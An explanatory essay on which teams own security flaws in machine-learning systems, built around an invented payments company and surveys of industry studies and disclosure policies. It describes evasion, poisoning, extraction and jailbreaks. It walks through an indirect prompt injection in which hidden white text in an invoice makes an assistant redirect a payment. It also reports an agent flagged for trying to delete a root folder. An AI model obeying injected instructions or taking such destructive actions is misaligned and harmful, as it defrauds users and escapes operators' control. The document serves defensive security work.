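# Who fixes security flaws in machine-learning systems: how security teams and machine-learning teams define vulnerabilities and divide the defence

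## Why a flaw in a trained model has no obvious owner

Machine learning is a way of building software that gets its behaviour from examples. To catch fraudulent payments, programmers can write rules, such as one that holds any large transfer to a new account. Alternatively, they can give a training program millions of past payments, each labelled honest or fraudulent, and the program adjusts a large set of numbers until the predictions made with them closely match the labels. The model is those numbers together with the procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. A part of a system that gets its behaviour this way is called a learned component.

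Attackers can make learned components misbehave. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the subject back to 1988 and describes work from 2004 on getting spam past filters. Companies have not settled whether the machine-learning (ML) team or the security team should respond. The ML team collects data for a learned component, then trains, evaluates and maintains it. The security team looks for, ranks and responds to ways an attacker could harm the company's systems or users. It deals with vulnerabilities, which are roughly conditions that let someone violate a system's security policy, though definitions differ. When an attacker fools a model, the ML team may see a security problem, while the security team may see an inaccurate model.

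Larkfield, an invented company, makes payments on behalf of small businesses. It runs two learned components. The first is a fraud classifier that Larkfield trained in-house on its own payment records. The classifier scores each payment, and the payment system holds any that score above a threshold. The second is an invoice assistant that reads customers' incoming e-mail, picks out the invoices and can send payment requests. Larkfield built the assistant on a language model that it rents from a supplier and cannot inspect or retrain.

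At Larkfield, a separate data team collects and labels payment records. The ML team trains the fraud classifier on those records, tests it and retrains it every month. The application team writes the ordinary software around the classifier and the assistant, including the connection to customers' mailboxes and the code that turns the assistant's output into a payment request. The security team receives reports from outsiders and handles attacks. A product manager decides what the assistant may do and when it launches.

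### Average performance and the worst input

The ML team tests the fraud classifier on payments it did not see in training and counts how often it is right. Nobody expects a perfect score. *The Spherical Cow of ML Security*, an opinion post from AI Village, a community that works on the security of AI, treats this as a kind of social contract in which vendors sell models with an explicit or implicit measure of how well they work, and customers accept the mistakes that measure allows. The post adds that if outsiders cannot check the overall error rate, a company can blame any single failure on the errors the model is allowed to make.

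The security team assumes an adversary who chooses the inputs, and it wants to know the worst that this person could get the model to do. The error rate for typical customers is little help in judging this. Vassilev and colleagues call accuracy "average-case" performance and robustness, which is a system's ability to withstand attack, "worst-case" performance.

An attacker can exploit a flaw reliably while the model's overall accuracy barely changes. Suppose the ML team tests a fraud classifier on 100,000 payments and it gets 99,000 right, an accuracy of 99%. Among the errors are small fraudulent payments to accounts more than two years old. The training records contained few frauds of that type, and the model learned to treat old accounts as safe. A fraudster sends a few trial payments, notes which ones go through, and buys access to some old accounts. The next month brings 100,000 ordinary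 payments, on which the model does as well as before, and 50 from the fraudster. All 50 pass, and the accuracy the ML team measures falls from 99% to 98.95%.

The two measures also differ mathematically. Let f(x) be the model's answer on a payment x, and let y be the right answer. Accuracy is the probability that f(x) = y when x comes from the ordinary stream of payments. Let A(x) be the set of versions of x, including x itself, that an attacker could submit and still get what he wants. Robust accuracy, the worst-case measure, is the probability that f gives the right answer on *every* member of A(x). Since A(x) includes x, robust accuracy can never be higher than accuracy, but it can be far lower. A model with 99% overall accuracy can have zero robust accuracy on fraudulent payments.

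Competent ML engineers don't judge a fraud model on accuracy alone, because if one payment in a hundred is fraudulent, a model that lets everything through is 99% accurate and useless. They also report precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, and recall, the share of frauds that the model flags. But recall is an average over the frauds in a dataset, and an attacker can compose new ones. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), which proposes an attack on card-fraud detection, measures a classifier's performance on a dataset separately from an attack's success. On one of its datasets, both of the classifiers it tested scored 1.00 for accuracy, precision and recall. It judges an attack by the percentage of the attacker's frauds that succeed, and a perfect score on the dataset does not limit that percentage.

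Breaking an average down by subgroup helps somewhat. AI Village gives the example of a product that catches 99.995% of all malicious software but only 99.0% of ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands money to unlock them. The product misses ransomware at 200 times its overall miss rate. But a breakdown finds weak spots only in the categories that somebody thought to measure.

As a worst case for a financial model, *Boundary on the Table* (2025) reports an attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against every classifier tested on a credit-card approval dataset, from standard decision-tree ensembles to newer neural networks. The attack was black-box, meaning the attacker could submit inputs and see outputs but knew nothing about the model's internals. *Foe for Fraud* (2025), using real card transactions, found that attacks built with full knowledge of one fraud model also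 worked against a model of a different design. A fraudster might therefore develop an attack on his own model before trying it on Larkfield's. In both studies, researchers ran their own attacks on datasets. A live payment system also has fixed rules, limits on repeated attempts and people who review unusual cases, so the 95% figure is not a forecast for Larkfield.

AI Village goes further and doubts that the elaborate attacks in the research literature are common in practice, because crude tricks are so much easier. Recorded attacks partly support this. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake log-in pages that collect passwords) that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, and the attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images. In another case, according to US prosecutors,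 a man used wigs to get fake driver's licences past a face-recognition check in a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. The attacker still chooses the input in these crude attacks, so they belong to the worst case as much as optimised attacks do. But they make it harder to say who owns the flaw, because a blurred logo or a wig looks a lot like the ordinary bad data on which models already fail.

The security team's usual signals do not help much either. In Microsoft's guidance for sorting reports about AI systems, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) point out that an attack of this type can damage a model's classification performance without any access violation. The fraudster did not break into any system at Larkfield, and Larkfield's logs contain 50 valid payments.

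### Five ways to attack a learned component

The fraudster used evasion, changing an input so that the model gave a wrong output. He could also have started earlier with poisoning, which means tampering with the training data to change what the model learns. For months, he might have run small honest payments through the accounts he planned to use, so that the data team would label that pattern as safe. Vassilev and colleagues report large-scale poisoning attempts on Gmail's spam filter around 2016, in which attackers sent millions of e-mails to shift what the filter learned.

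Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour by querying it many times. Vassilev and colleagues say an attacker can't make an exact copy, but a model that performs about as well is often enough. The attacker can then test evasions on the copy, and Larkfield will have no logs of those tests.

The remaining two attacks apply to language models, and therefore to the invoice assistant. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text before it. A developer steers it with a prompt, which usually combines the developer's instructions with the material the model should work on. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in that material and the model follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes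 a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve him for interview.

A jailbreak is a prompt a user writes to make a model break its provider's content rules. A Larkfield customer might use one to get the assistant to write a phishing e-mail. People often confuse jailbreaks with injections because the wording can be identical, but a jailbreak is carried out by the user, while an indirect injection comes from a third party and often has the user as its victim.

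### A bug has a line to correct

Security teams have a routine for fixing coding bugs, and it works especially well for SQL injection. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. If a programmer builds a query by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a web form, a visitor can type SQL that the database will run. The fix is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Whoever maintains the code owns the bug and changes the faulty lines. A tester then repeats the attack and sees it fail, and the rest of the program works as before.

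Larkfield's classifier has no such line. The fraudster's payments pass because of the way a great many numbers combine. Those numbers came from the payment records, the labels, the choice of which payment details to feed in, and a training method that optimises average performance. The threshold, which someone picked by hand, also matters. One could blame any of these, and no single team owns them all. AI Village warns that retraining may not help, since adding a single bad sample to millions might not change the model's behaviour. The alternative it mentions is to override the model by hand for that sample, which stops one attack without changing the model.

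Even a repair that works can make the model worse by the ML team's measure. Suppose the team retrains the classifier to flag more small payments to old accounts. It now stops all 50 of the fraudster's payments, but it also holds 200 honest ones that it used to let through. Accuracy for the month drops from 98.95% to 98.80%. The company may well prefer this, since a held payment leads to a phone call and a fraud costs money, but an ML team whose target is accuracy has a reason to reject the change. The same trade-off appears in research on adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks during training and add them to the data with the correct labels. It is among the defences that have held up best against evasion, but Vassilev and colleagues say that it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

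In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) asked what would happen if security teams handled flaws in machine-learning systems with their normal procedures. They distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which reduces the harm but leaves the cause in place. Their test case was gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, which adjusts a model's numbers step by step to reduce its error. They knew of no secure way to train a model with it. They also had trouble identifying anyone to report the flaw to, because gradient descent has no vendor and no standards body maintains it. Conventional security has dealt with flaws in algorithms rather than in code before, including in the cryptographic algorithm MD5, but MD5 had a published standard with a body behind it, and engineers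 could switch to stronger algorithms.

David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one parameterised queries provided for SQL injection, because a language model has no separate channel for instructions. It receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's e-mail as a single sequence of tokens. He advises builders to assume that the model can be confused and to limit what it can do when that happens. This approach puts much of the defence in the software around the model, which at Larkfield is the work of people who had no part in training it.

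The two teams also lack a common vocabulary. Spring and colleagues observe that ML engineers rarely describe these problems in the terms of vulnerability management, and that even a shared phrase can be misunderstood. Researchers who attack models use "threat model" to mean a mathematical assumption about what the attacker can change, while operational security staff use it to mean an account of what attackers can do or have done.

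### A report arrives

An outside researcher writes to Larkfield's security team. She opened a test account and e-mailed it an ordinary-looking invoice that included, in white text on the white background, an instruction for the assistant to replace the bank details with hers and send the payment request at once. The assistant did so. She attaches the e-mail and a recording of her screen.

It is unclear who must act. The security team finds no stolen password or broken access control, since the assistant had permission to read the mailbox and request payments. The ML team has never worked on the supplier's model and could not retrain it. The application team's code passed on the model's request, as the specification required. The supplier sells a general-purpose model and did not decide to connect it to anyone's bank account. The product manager approved that connection after tests in which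 the assistant read nearly every invoice correctly.

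## Find out who defends the models now

Larkfield needs to know what each team already does before it argues about who should act on the researcher's report. Somebody may have tested the assistant by attacking it before launch, may be reading its logs, or may have the authority to switch it off immediately. Or each team may assume that another is responsible for these things. Researchers have asked people in industry about such work since at least 2020, but mostly those who build models and seldom security staff. Companies' published rules for reporting security flaws provide some further evidence.

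### The early studies

In 2020 Kumar and colleagues reported interviews with leaders of ML and security teams at 28 organisations. Most of the organisations had no tools to protect their ML systems and wanted guidance, according to *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023). *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study also found that most ML engineers and most incident responders (the security staff who deal with attacks in progress) lacked the skills to secure these systems. So in 2020 a manager could not have solved the problem just by giving it to one of the two teams.

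Bieringer and colleagues interviewed practitioners at small companies about how they think about attacks on models. Some thought the subject important, while others had not heard of it or were not worried. Many confused it with ordinary security, which they considered more relevant to their work. An engineer who is asked whether the model is secure may therefore answer truthfully about passwords on the server. Some interviewees also believed that defending the model was someone else's responsibility.

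Two larger studies examined awareness of security threats. Grosse and colleagues surveyed ML practitioners and found that their prior knowledge of ML security affected how concerned they were about attacks. Boenisch and colleagues found that their 72 participants had low awareness of security and privacy threats and tended to put working features first.

This research is too old for a manager to judge from it how common the same gaps are today. Much of it predates the rush to build products on language models rented from other companies. It also left open why people who knew about the attacks still had no defences.

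### Twenty-one people who build models

Mink and colleagues took up that question in the most detailed study so far of how ML practitioners see responsibility for defence. They interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers recruited through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. All had at least a year's experience of developing predictive models, or gathering data for them, in a company. Their work included sales forecasts, bank customers' data, speech transcription and military intelligence. The job advertisement didn't mention security or privacy, to avoid attracting people with a special interest in them. The interviewers also avoided the subject at first, to see who would raise it unprompted. Later they defined attacks on models for everyone and asked about defences.

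Nearly half of the participants had not known about such attacks, and 20 of the 21 had never put in a defence. Only one had tested a model against attacks before releasing it. None monitored a model for attacks, and one reported having a dedicated team for the problem.

The others still tested their models by measuring precision, recall and similar averages, and some also tried to break them by hand. One data scientist promised colleagues a treat if they could find an input that broke the model. These manual tests mostly looked for accidental errors in the input, such as negative numbers or an unexpected format, and Mink and colleagues doubt that they would reveal more sophisticated attacks. Some participants dealt with security teams, which inspected their systems and ran penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in). Those tests covered the infrastructure, so such a company can truthfully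 say that its security team has tested the fraud system even if nobody has tried to fool the model.

Monitoring had a similar gap. One engineer's team checked for shifts by comparing its current data with data from a month earlier. Others waited for a client to complain. Mink and colleagues think such checks might reveal an attack that greatly changes a model's performance or queries it repeatedly, but could miss evasion. The 50 payments from Larkfield's fraudster would barely show up in a monthly comparison.

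Interviewees gave different answers when asked who was responsible for protecting models. One engineer said, "It's not my problem, actually," and assigned it to the security programmer. A data scientist said that if an attack "creates a bug, it's a web development" responsibility. An analyst who forecast government finances left it to "the security guys or the IT guys", and a software engineer thought the owner of the company would be responsible for a breach. Another participant said that nobody cared about it in the companies where he worked. Mink and colleagues point out that participants assigned the job to others whether or not those people knew anything about attacks on models.

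A data scientist and manager in banking wasn't much worried about attacks on his organisation's models, because the security team would be the "first line of defense". But the organisation's clients could send inputs to the models and receive the outputs. A dishonest client could use ordinary queries to recover information about the data behind a model, without having to get past the security team. That team could have told the manager this, but he described it as "relatively isolated" and said they had never worked on a project together.

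The people who handle data were isolated too. Poisoning happens when a company collects its data and should be defended against then or during training, but the harm appears once the model is in use. Several data scientists did not know how their data had been gathered or checked, and one engineer who supplied data didn't know what the modellers would do with it. "We just get it from [the client] and then we train," said another participant. At Larkfield, the data team would have to warn the ML team about odd labels, and neither team may think of labels as something an attacker can tamper with.

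Some participants did more than their job required, including one who removed private information from a dataset without being asked. Others did only their assigned tasks, which rarely included defence. Deadlines left little time for it, and those who worked on financial models were reluctant to give up accuracy for security. One said that at a bank the security staff would have to adapt, "not the modelers". Another thought customers would accept a less accurate model if the project would otherwise collapse.

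These problems are not unique to machine learning. In *It's not my responsibility to write them*, Naji, Reichmann and colleagues studied product managers of ordinary software. They were concerned about a "diffusion of responsibility" for security and recommended ways to involve more people in it. When software includes a machine-learning model, there are more teams to pass the job to and less agreement that it is a security job.

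Mink and colleagues interviewed only people on the ML side, so when a participant said that security took care of attacks, they had no security team to ask. Such claims may have been true in some companies. The study also doesn't show how common any of this is, and Mink and colleagues warn against generalising. They chose participants for variety, and the sample leaned towards young men, so one dedicated team among 21 participants does not mean that 5% of companies have one. A freelancer may also know less than a permanent employee about what goes on elsewhere in the company, which would make defences look rarer than they are.

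### A small survey of both professions

Kakkad and colleagues included security people in their comparison of industry and academia, published in February 2026. For the industry half, they ran a ten-minute online survey of 12 professionals with varying experience of security, privacy and machine learning. Five said they had encountered security vulnerabilities in ML projects. The main finding is that concern about attacks on models was associated with a background in security, not machine learning.

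The survey's evidence linking concern to a security background is weak. The p-value, which is the probability of seeing a link at least as strong as the observed one by chance if none exists, is 0.017 for security education and 0.035 for security work experience. For machine learning, the values are 0.101 and 0.056, so work experience in the two fields falls just on either side of the usual 0.05 cut-off. The survey ran six such tests on the same 12 people. A common correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.008, and neither security result passes that. Some percentages elsewhere in the survey are also impossible for a group of 12 people.

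Part of the recruitment was at a conference in 2023, so the answers may be about as old as Mink's. The survey had no question about who was responsible for defence. It weakly supports the idea, which the larger studies also suggest, that people who learned machine learning without security are less likely to look for attackers.

### Teams that build on language models

The best recent evidence on ownership comes from one company, IBM. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 of its developers, from different product teams, who were building AI agents. These systems use a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions with outside tools. Larkfield's invoice assistant is a modest example. In one exercise, each developer chose a risk their team had tried to reduce and mapped its causes, its consequences and the controls against both.

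These developers were much more alert to attack than Mink's participants. Ten of the 35 worried that the resources their agents could reach might be attacked or damaged. One, whose agent handled bank transactions, wanted protection against prompt injection at every step. The developers had put in controls such as access restrictions, validation and human approval, but lacked reliable ways to check whether the controls worked.

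Ownership was still a problem. Fifteen of the 35 described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or that they thought lay outside their role. One said "I'm the tech guy". He would make his agent as reproducible as he could and considered the rest the organisation's responsibility. Six described teams with conflicting priorities. In one case, an agent depended on another team's tool, whose code had introduced a vulnerability. Fixing it was "not a priority" for that team, so the agent's developers looked for workarounds.

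The interviews also include a case in which IBM's cybersecurity staff flagged an agent for trying to find and delete a root folder, the top level of a computer's file system. Security teams already look for this kind of activity, but they have much less to notice when an assistant stays within its permissions, as Larkfield's did.

All 35 developers had worked on reducing risks, and IBM had an AI ethics board and governance software, so one would expect ownership to be clearer there than at most companies. However, Lee and colleagues spoke only to developers and counted risks of every sort, including unreliable answers and breaches of regulations, so the figure of 15 is not specific to security. Their results and Mink's also don't establish a trend, because Lee's study covers a single large company and Mink's covers a mixture of freelancers. In both studies, people saw their responsibility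 as ending at their own component.

In companies that rent a model, the people who evaluate it may not be ML engineers. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) reports interviews with 19 people about how they evaluate language-model products. Six were research professionals, four were designers, four were software engineers, three were data scientists and two worked in marketing. None had a security role. The study was about quality, so it isn't evidence that their companies neglected security. But someone who says "we evaluated the model" may mean that a designer judged whether the summaries read well.

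If a company answers that it has a red team, a group that attacks its own systems to find weaknesses, that also needs a follow-up question. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did or studied such work on generative AI. Those at outsourcing firms described it as playing the part of a hacker. Many others meant checking for harmful content, and at one social media platform the team worked through a fixed list of keywords. Three participants were engineers who doubled as red teamers, and more than half of the sample had under a year's experience. One outsourced red teamer said leadership had ordered his team to stop its attacks because "They want the blue team to win" (the blue team are the defenders). Ren and colleagues selected people whose work concerned harm to users, so the sample leans towards content. Larkfield should still ask whether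 a red team has ever tried to redirect a payment.

### The missing half of the interviews

Since Kumar's study, few researchers have asked security teams whether they defend their companies' models. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) covers staff at 17 organisations who work in security operations centres, the units that watch a company's systems for signs of attack. But it is about whether they use language models in their own work and what risks that brings, not whether they would notice an attack on a model that another department runs.

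Industry polls cover more people, and their questions are vaguer. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, reported in *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* that 28% of respondents placed ultimate responsibility for AI with the board or executives, 18% with the chief information or technology officer and 13% with the chief information security officer. Another 20% did not know. In a survey by the vendor Acuvity on who leads AI security, reported by Security Magazine, chief information officers came first with 29% and chief information security officers came fourth with 14.5%.

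Both polls put the head of security well down the list, but neither shows who defends a model. A board can be ultimately responsible for a fraud classifier without knowing that it exists. Acuvity's survey also covered employees who use AI tools without permission, so its "AI security" includes much more than attacks on the company's own models. For Larkfield, the most useful figure is the one in five who didn't know, because ISACA asked about the top of the organisation, where responsibility is probably easiest to name.

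### What AI companies accept from outsiders

Interviews depend on what people know and are willing to say, but anyone can check a company's disclosure policy, a public document that tells outsiders how to report a security flaw and which flaws count. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the policies of 264 AI vendors listed by the market-research firm Gartner. They searched the vendors' websites, the platforms that host bug bounties (programmes that pay for reports) and a standard file in which websites can list a security contact.

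The study found no reporting channel at 96 of the 264 vendors (36%). Forty percent ran bug bounties, another 16% accepted reports without paying, and the remaining 21 vendors gave little more than an address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Companies that supply models did best. About half of them mentioned AI, and only 8% had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of vendors of data-science and machine-learning platforms.

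Piao and colleagues extracted 140 statements from the policies that mention AI. Each statement lists a type of flaw as in or out of scope. The counts are below.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Harm to the system, however caused** | | |
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation (doing what one has no permission to do) | 8 | 0 |
| System integrity | 5 | 1 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 1 |
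| Authentication (proving who one is) | 2 | 0 |
| Resource consumption | 1 | 1 |
| **Attacks on the model** | | |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Inference (learning about the training data from outputs) | 4 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples (inputs made to cause errors) | 4 | 1 |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| **Features of generative AI** | | |
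| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Information disclosure | 7 | 2 |
| Policy violations | 4 | 1 |
| Hallucination (confident false output) | 1 | 6 |
| Other | 3 | 4 |

The paper's percentages vary slightly between its introduction and its results, so the counts are safer to cite. Many are too small to rank one type of flaw above another, but the differences between the groups are clearer. Vendors accepted 29 of 32 flaws in the first group, 40 of 58 in the second and 25 of 50 in the third. They most often accepted flaws defined by a familiar harm, such as reaching another customer's data, and least often those defined by what the model wrote.

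With the same e-mail and recording, Larkfield's researcher could describe her finding in two ways. She could call it a prompt injection, a type that ten policies accept and four reject, or she could say that a stranger can make Larkfield request payments without authority, a type that eight accept and none rejects.

Eight of the vendors that ruled out a type of flaw pointed to a lack of demonstrable security impact, and seven said that the supposed attack was expected behaviour for a model. Five excluded results that a tester could not reproduce consistently, and four considered the risk low. Two, including OpenAI, said that they could not patch the flaw. OpenAI said that these issues cannot be "fixed directly", and Larkfield has the same difficulty with its classifier. Each reason can be sound in a particular case, but they all leave open who will deal with the flaw instead.

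Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles:

- **Proactive (46 vendors).** These say, in more or less detail, how to report AI flaws. Nine actively encourage such reports, with examples or testing guides, among them Google and Microsoft. Another 29 add AI products or flaws to an existing list with little explanation. The last eight exclude AI flaws from the main programme and offer a separate channel without rewards.
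- **Silent (115 vendors).** Their own policies don't address AI flaws, although 49 of them use a bounty platform that does provide a category for such reports.
- **Restrictive (103 vendors).** This group combines the 96 vendors without a channel and seven that explicitly refuse AI reports. The bank Nubank describes its exclusion of language-model applications as temporary.

Vendors may still fix AI vulnerabilities that their policies don't mention. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has a policy that doesn't mention them, yet it has patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. Bounties also indicate how seriously vendors take these flaws. Of 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 used their usual reward scale, nine paid more than for most comparable flaws and four paid less.

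A policy also reveals little about what happens after a report arrives. Some of the separate channels are addresses for safety problems, and at least one vendor refers people to its AI developers. Piao and colleagues offer what they call a provocative simplification, in which software engineers receive the traditional bugs and data scientists receive the AI ones. They call for future research into which department gets these AI reports. Their method also could not observe private bounty programmes or internal testing, so a vendor with no public policy may still defend its models well.

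The sample leaves out companies that merely put a chatbot on their website, and it may not represent small firms that build on other companies' models. Larkfield is probably more like those small firms than like Google. The policies also change quickly. The researchers found AI-related changes at seven companies in 2023, at least 20 in 2024 and more than 15 in 2025 up to August, when their data ends. Anyone who wants to know a vendor's position will need to read its current policy.

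### An audit of your own models

Nobody can look up the answer for a particular company in these studies, but finding it takes only a few conversations. Begin with a list of every learned component in use, including rented ones. For each, put three questions to the ML team and the security team separately:

1. Who tests it against attack, and when did they last do so?
2. Who watches it for attacks while it is in use?
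3. Who may take it offline, and how quickly could they do it?

The fourth step, and the one companies are most likely to skip, is to compare the answers. A manager needs to hear where the two teams disagree, but asking them in one meeting tends to produce a single agreed answer. Asking only managers is also risky. In a survey by SANS (2026), a security training organisation, half of leaders believed their organisation had a formal AI programme, but practitioners disagreed.

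Each answer should name a person, not just a team, and include something to look at, such as the last test report or alert. The question about taking a model offline needs the most detailed answer, because people will have to act on it in a hurry. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* recommends knowing who can halt a process that uses AI, under what conditions and how quickly, and having a tested fallback. If Larkfield turns off its fraud classifier, it must hold every payment or let every payment through until someone writes rules to replace it.

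Suppose that Larkfield runs the audit and gets these answers.

| Model and question | ML team | Security team | After checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud classifier: who tests it? | We do, every month | An outside firm, every year | The ML team measures accuracy, and the firm attacks the servers |
| Fraud classifier: who watches it? | Security | The ML team | Nobody looks for attacks |
| Fraud classifier: who can stop it? | The head of payments | The ML team | The head of payments can, but has no fallback |
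| Invoice assistant: who tests it? | The supplier | The product manager | The product manager tried ordinary invoices |
| Invoice assistant: who watches it? | The application team | The application team | The application team records crashes |
| Invoice assistant: who can stop it? | Security | The product manager | The product manager can, in office hours |

The two teams disagree in five of the six rows. In the sixth, both wrongly name the application team, which looks for software failures and has never thought to check the assistant's payment requests for fraud. So Larkfield should ask each person named whether they know about the job.

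## Agree on what counts as a vulnerability

Larkfield could put a name in every row of its audit and still not know what to do about the researcher's e-mail. If staff call her finding a vulnerability, it gets a severity rating, a deadline and an owner, whereas if they call it a model mistake, it becomes one more example to consider when somebody next improves the product. The two teams can agree on every fact and still classify the finding differently, because they mean different things by "vulnerability".

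### A broken security policy

Spring and colleagues use the definition of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps people who find security flaws and the makers of the affected software deal with those flaws. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A security policy is a set of rules about who may do what with a system, such as "only the account holder may approve new bank details". A rule is explicit if somebody wrote it down, and implicit if everyone involved would agree to it when asked.

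CERT/CC's definition covers configuration, design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems and changes in a system's surroundings, as well as programming errors. Householder, one of Spring's co-authors, has pointed out that no building was vulnerable to being hit by an aeroplane until there were aeroplanes. Similarly, a language model that obeys instructions hidden in white text in an invoice poses little risk until someone connects it to a payment system. Larkfield's security team can therefore call the combination a vulnerability without finding a faulty line of code in either part.

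The fraud classifier is harder to judge because nobody promised that it would catch every fraud. Spring and colleagues suggest that the acceptable rates of false alarms and misses could serve as the policy. An attacker could then violate the policy by sending a normally rare type of input often enough to push the model past those rates. Spring and colleagues add that security analysts can find such policies difficult to reason about.

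Suppose that 1,000 of Larkfield's 100,000 ordinary payments in a month are frauds, that the classifier misses 80 of them, and that the company's policy tolerates missing one fraud in ten. The fraudster's 50 payments bring the misses to 130 out of 1,050, or 12.4%, which is over the limit. If he had stopped at 22, the rate would have been 102 out of 1,022, just under 10%. Under this policy, Larkfield would have had no vulnerability, even though he would have used the same method and all 22 payments would have gone through.

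### Numbering the flaws in models

Spring and colleagues also hoped to get the two professions talking by creating a "trading zone", the historian Peter Galison's term for a place where groups with different customs exchange things that each can use in its own work. Such trade depends on objects that both sides recognise. They proposed using the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a public number for one known vulnerability in one product. Security teams already organise much of their work around these numbers, and ML researchers might learn some of the language of security from them.

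Assigning CVE numbers to training algorithms such as gradient descent had awkward results in the thought experiment. US rules require federal agencies to patch known vulnerabilities, which in practice means those with a CVE, and many companies have similar policies. But the entry for gradient descent would stay open indefinitely because there is no known fix. The standard severity score assumes a reasonable worst case, so an algorithm that might end up steering a car scores the maximum of 10. Scanning tools look for vulnerable versions of software, so they couldn't identify which products contained a model trained with the algorithm.

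One advantage of giving CVE numbers to individual trained models was that an entry could offer specific advice about a named attack on a named model. Spring and colleagues gave the example of a printed T-shirt that hid its wearer from two widely used person detectors, where the advice could be to use infrared cameras or enforce a dress code. However, every trained model would have had an open entry, since an attacker who knew its defences could beat it. Researchers might also stop sharing models if they saw a CVE number as a mark against their work.

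The paper makes no firm recommendation. Under the CVE rules of the time, the gradient descent flaw seemed to qualify as a vulnerability, but several of its authors and CERT/CC's analysts preferred to call it a weakness, a type of fault not tied to any one product. MITRE, the US non-profit that maintains the CVE list, keeps a separate catalogue of weaknesses. Larkfield needs this distinction. "Language models may follow instructions hidden in what they read" describes a weakness, while "A stranger can redirect payments through our invoice assistant" describes a vulnerability that Larkfield can do something about.

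In 2023 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, the report of an expert workshop held the year before. The report accepted that AI vulnerabilities do not fit neatly among the flaws that a patch can fix, but it recommended that companies and researchers experiment with extending existing security processes to cover them. This advice came from the workshop and was not based on a trial, though companies have since tried it.

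### Judging by the damage

A manager dealing with a leak may care more about what happened than about how policy is defined. On this outcome view, a system has a vulnerability if someone could obtain data, alter it or stop a service without permission. Security teams call these losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. If a stranger has read a customer's invoices, the company has a vulnerability, whether he typed SQL into a web form or hid an instruction to a model in an e-mail.

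Outsiders can demonstrate such harms, and companies already have to deal with them. Piao and colleagues read AI vendors' policies and found that the vendors were most willing to accept reports of familiar harms. Practitioners also seem to focus on the harm when a model is stolen, according to *Position: Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024). They tend not to distinguish between copying the model's file from a server and extracting the model through queries, since either way the model has leaked.

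But the route matters when someone has to prevent the next theft. Locking down the server doesn't stop a thief who sends queries, and Bieringer and colleagues warn that a company that ignores the difference may miss the cause and choose the wrong mitigation. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes a related point using blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts data one bit at a time from a database that is working as designed. The vulnerability is in the application that let the attacker send the queries.

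The outcome also has to include harm that could happen but hasn't yet. The researcher used a test account and stole nothing, but Larkfield would be foolish to wait for a real theft. To assess possible harm, people have to judge how likely it is and how someone would cause it, so they have to consider the route as well as the outcome.

### A weakness that nearly every model has

Bieringer and colleagues go further and argue that AI security needs its own kind of reporting. They keep the usual meanings of weakness and vulnerability but want reports to record which weaknesses an attacker exploited, and in what sort of system. Evasion can work against almost any model that takes inputs, whatever algorithm produced it, so another report that a model is open to evasion adds little.

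Several differences from ordinary software lead them to this view:

- **Number of incidents.** An attack on a model may consist of a single altered input. There are often dozens of ways to compute such an input, and sometimes hundreds, so one weakness can lead to a great many incidents.
- **Cause.** Bad behaviour may come from poisoned data, poor data, a reused model or faulty code, and it may be impossible to prove which.
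- **Setting.** A vision system that confuses red and green is dangerous in a self-driving car and much less so at a supermarket checkout that sorts apples.

This would help Larkfield with its fraudster. A note that he used old accounts and small sums would give the ML team something specific to test, unlike "the classifier is vulnerable to evasion". The researcher's report would also qualify, because Bieringer and colleagues include attacks demonstrated in security tests.

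Their claim that adapting the existing processes is "doomed to fail" is too strong. It applies better to weaknesses shared by all models than to particular products. Most systems that read e-mail with a language model share a weakness, but only some can send a payment request to a stranger's account. A customer choosing between two products would want to know which one can do this.

### Flaws without an attacker

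All the definitions so far concern security, but some serious model failures are not security problems. A hiring model may rate women lower than equally qualified men even if no one has attacked it. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, propose the wider term "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". They want outsiders to be able to report flaws through a process like the one for vulnerabilities.

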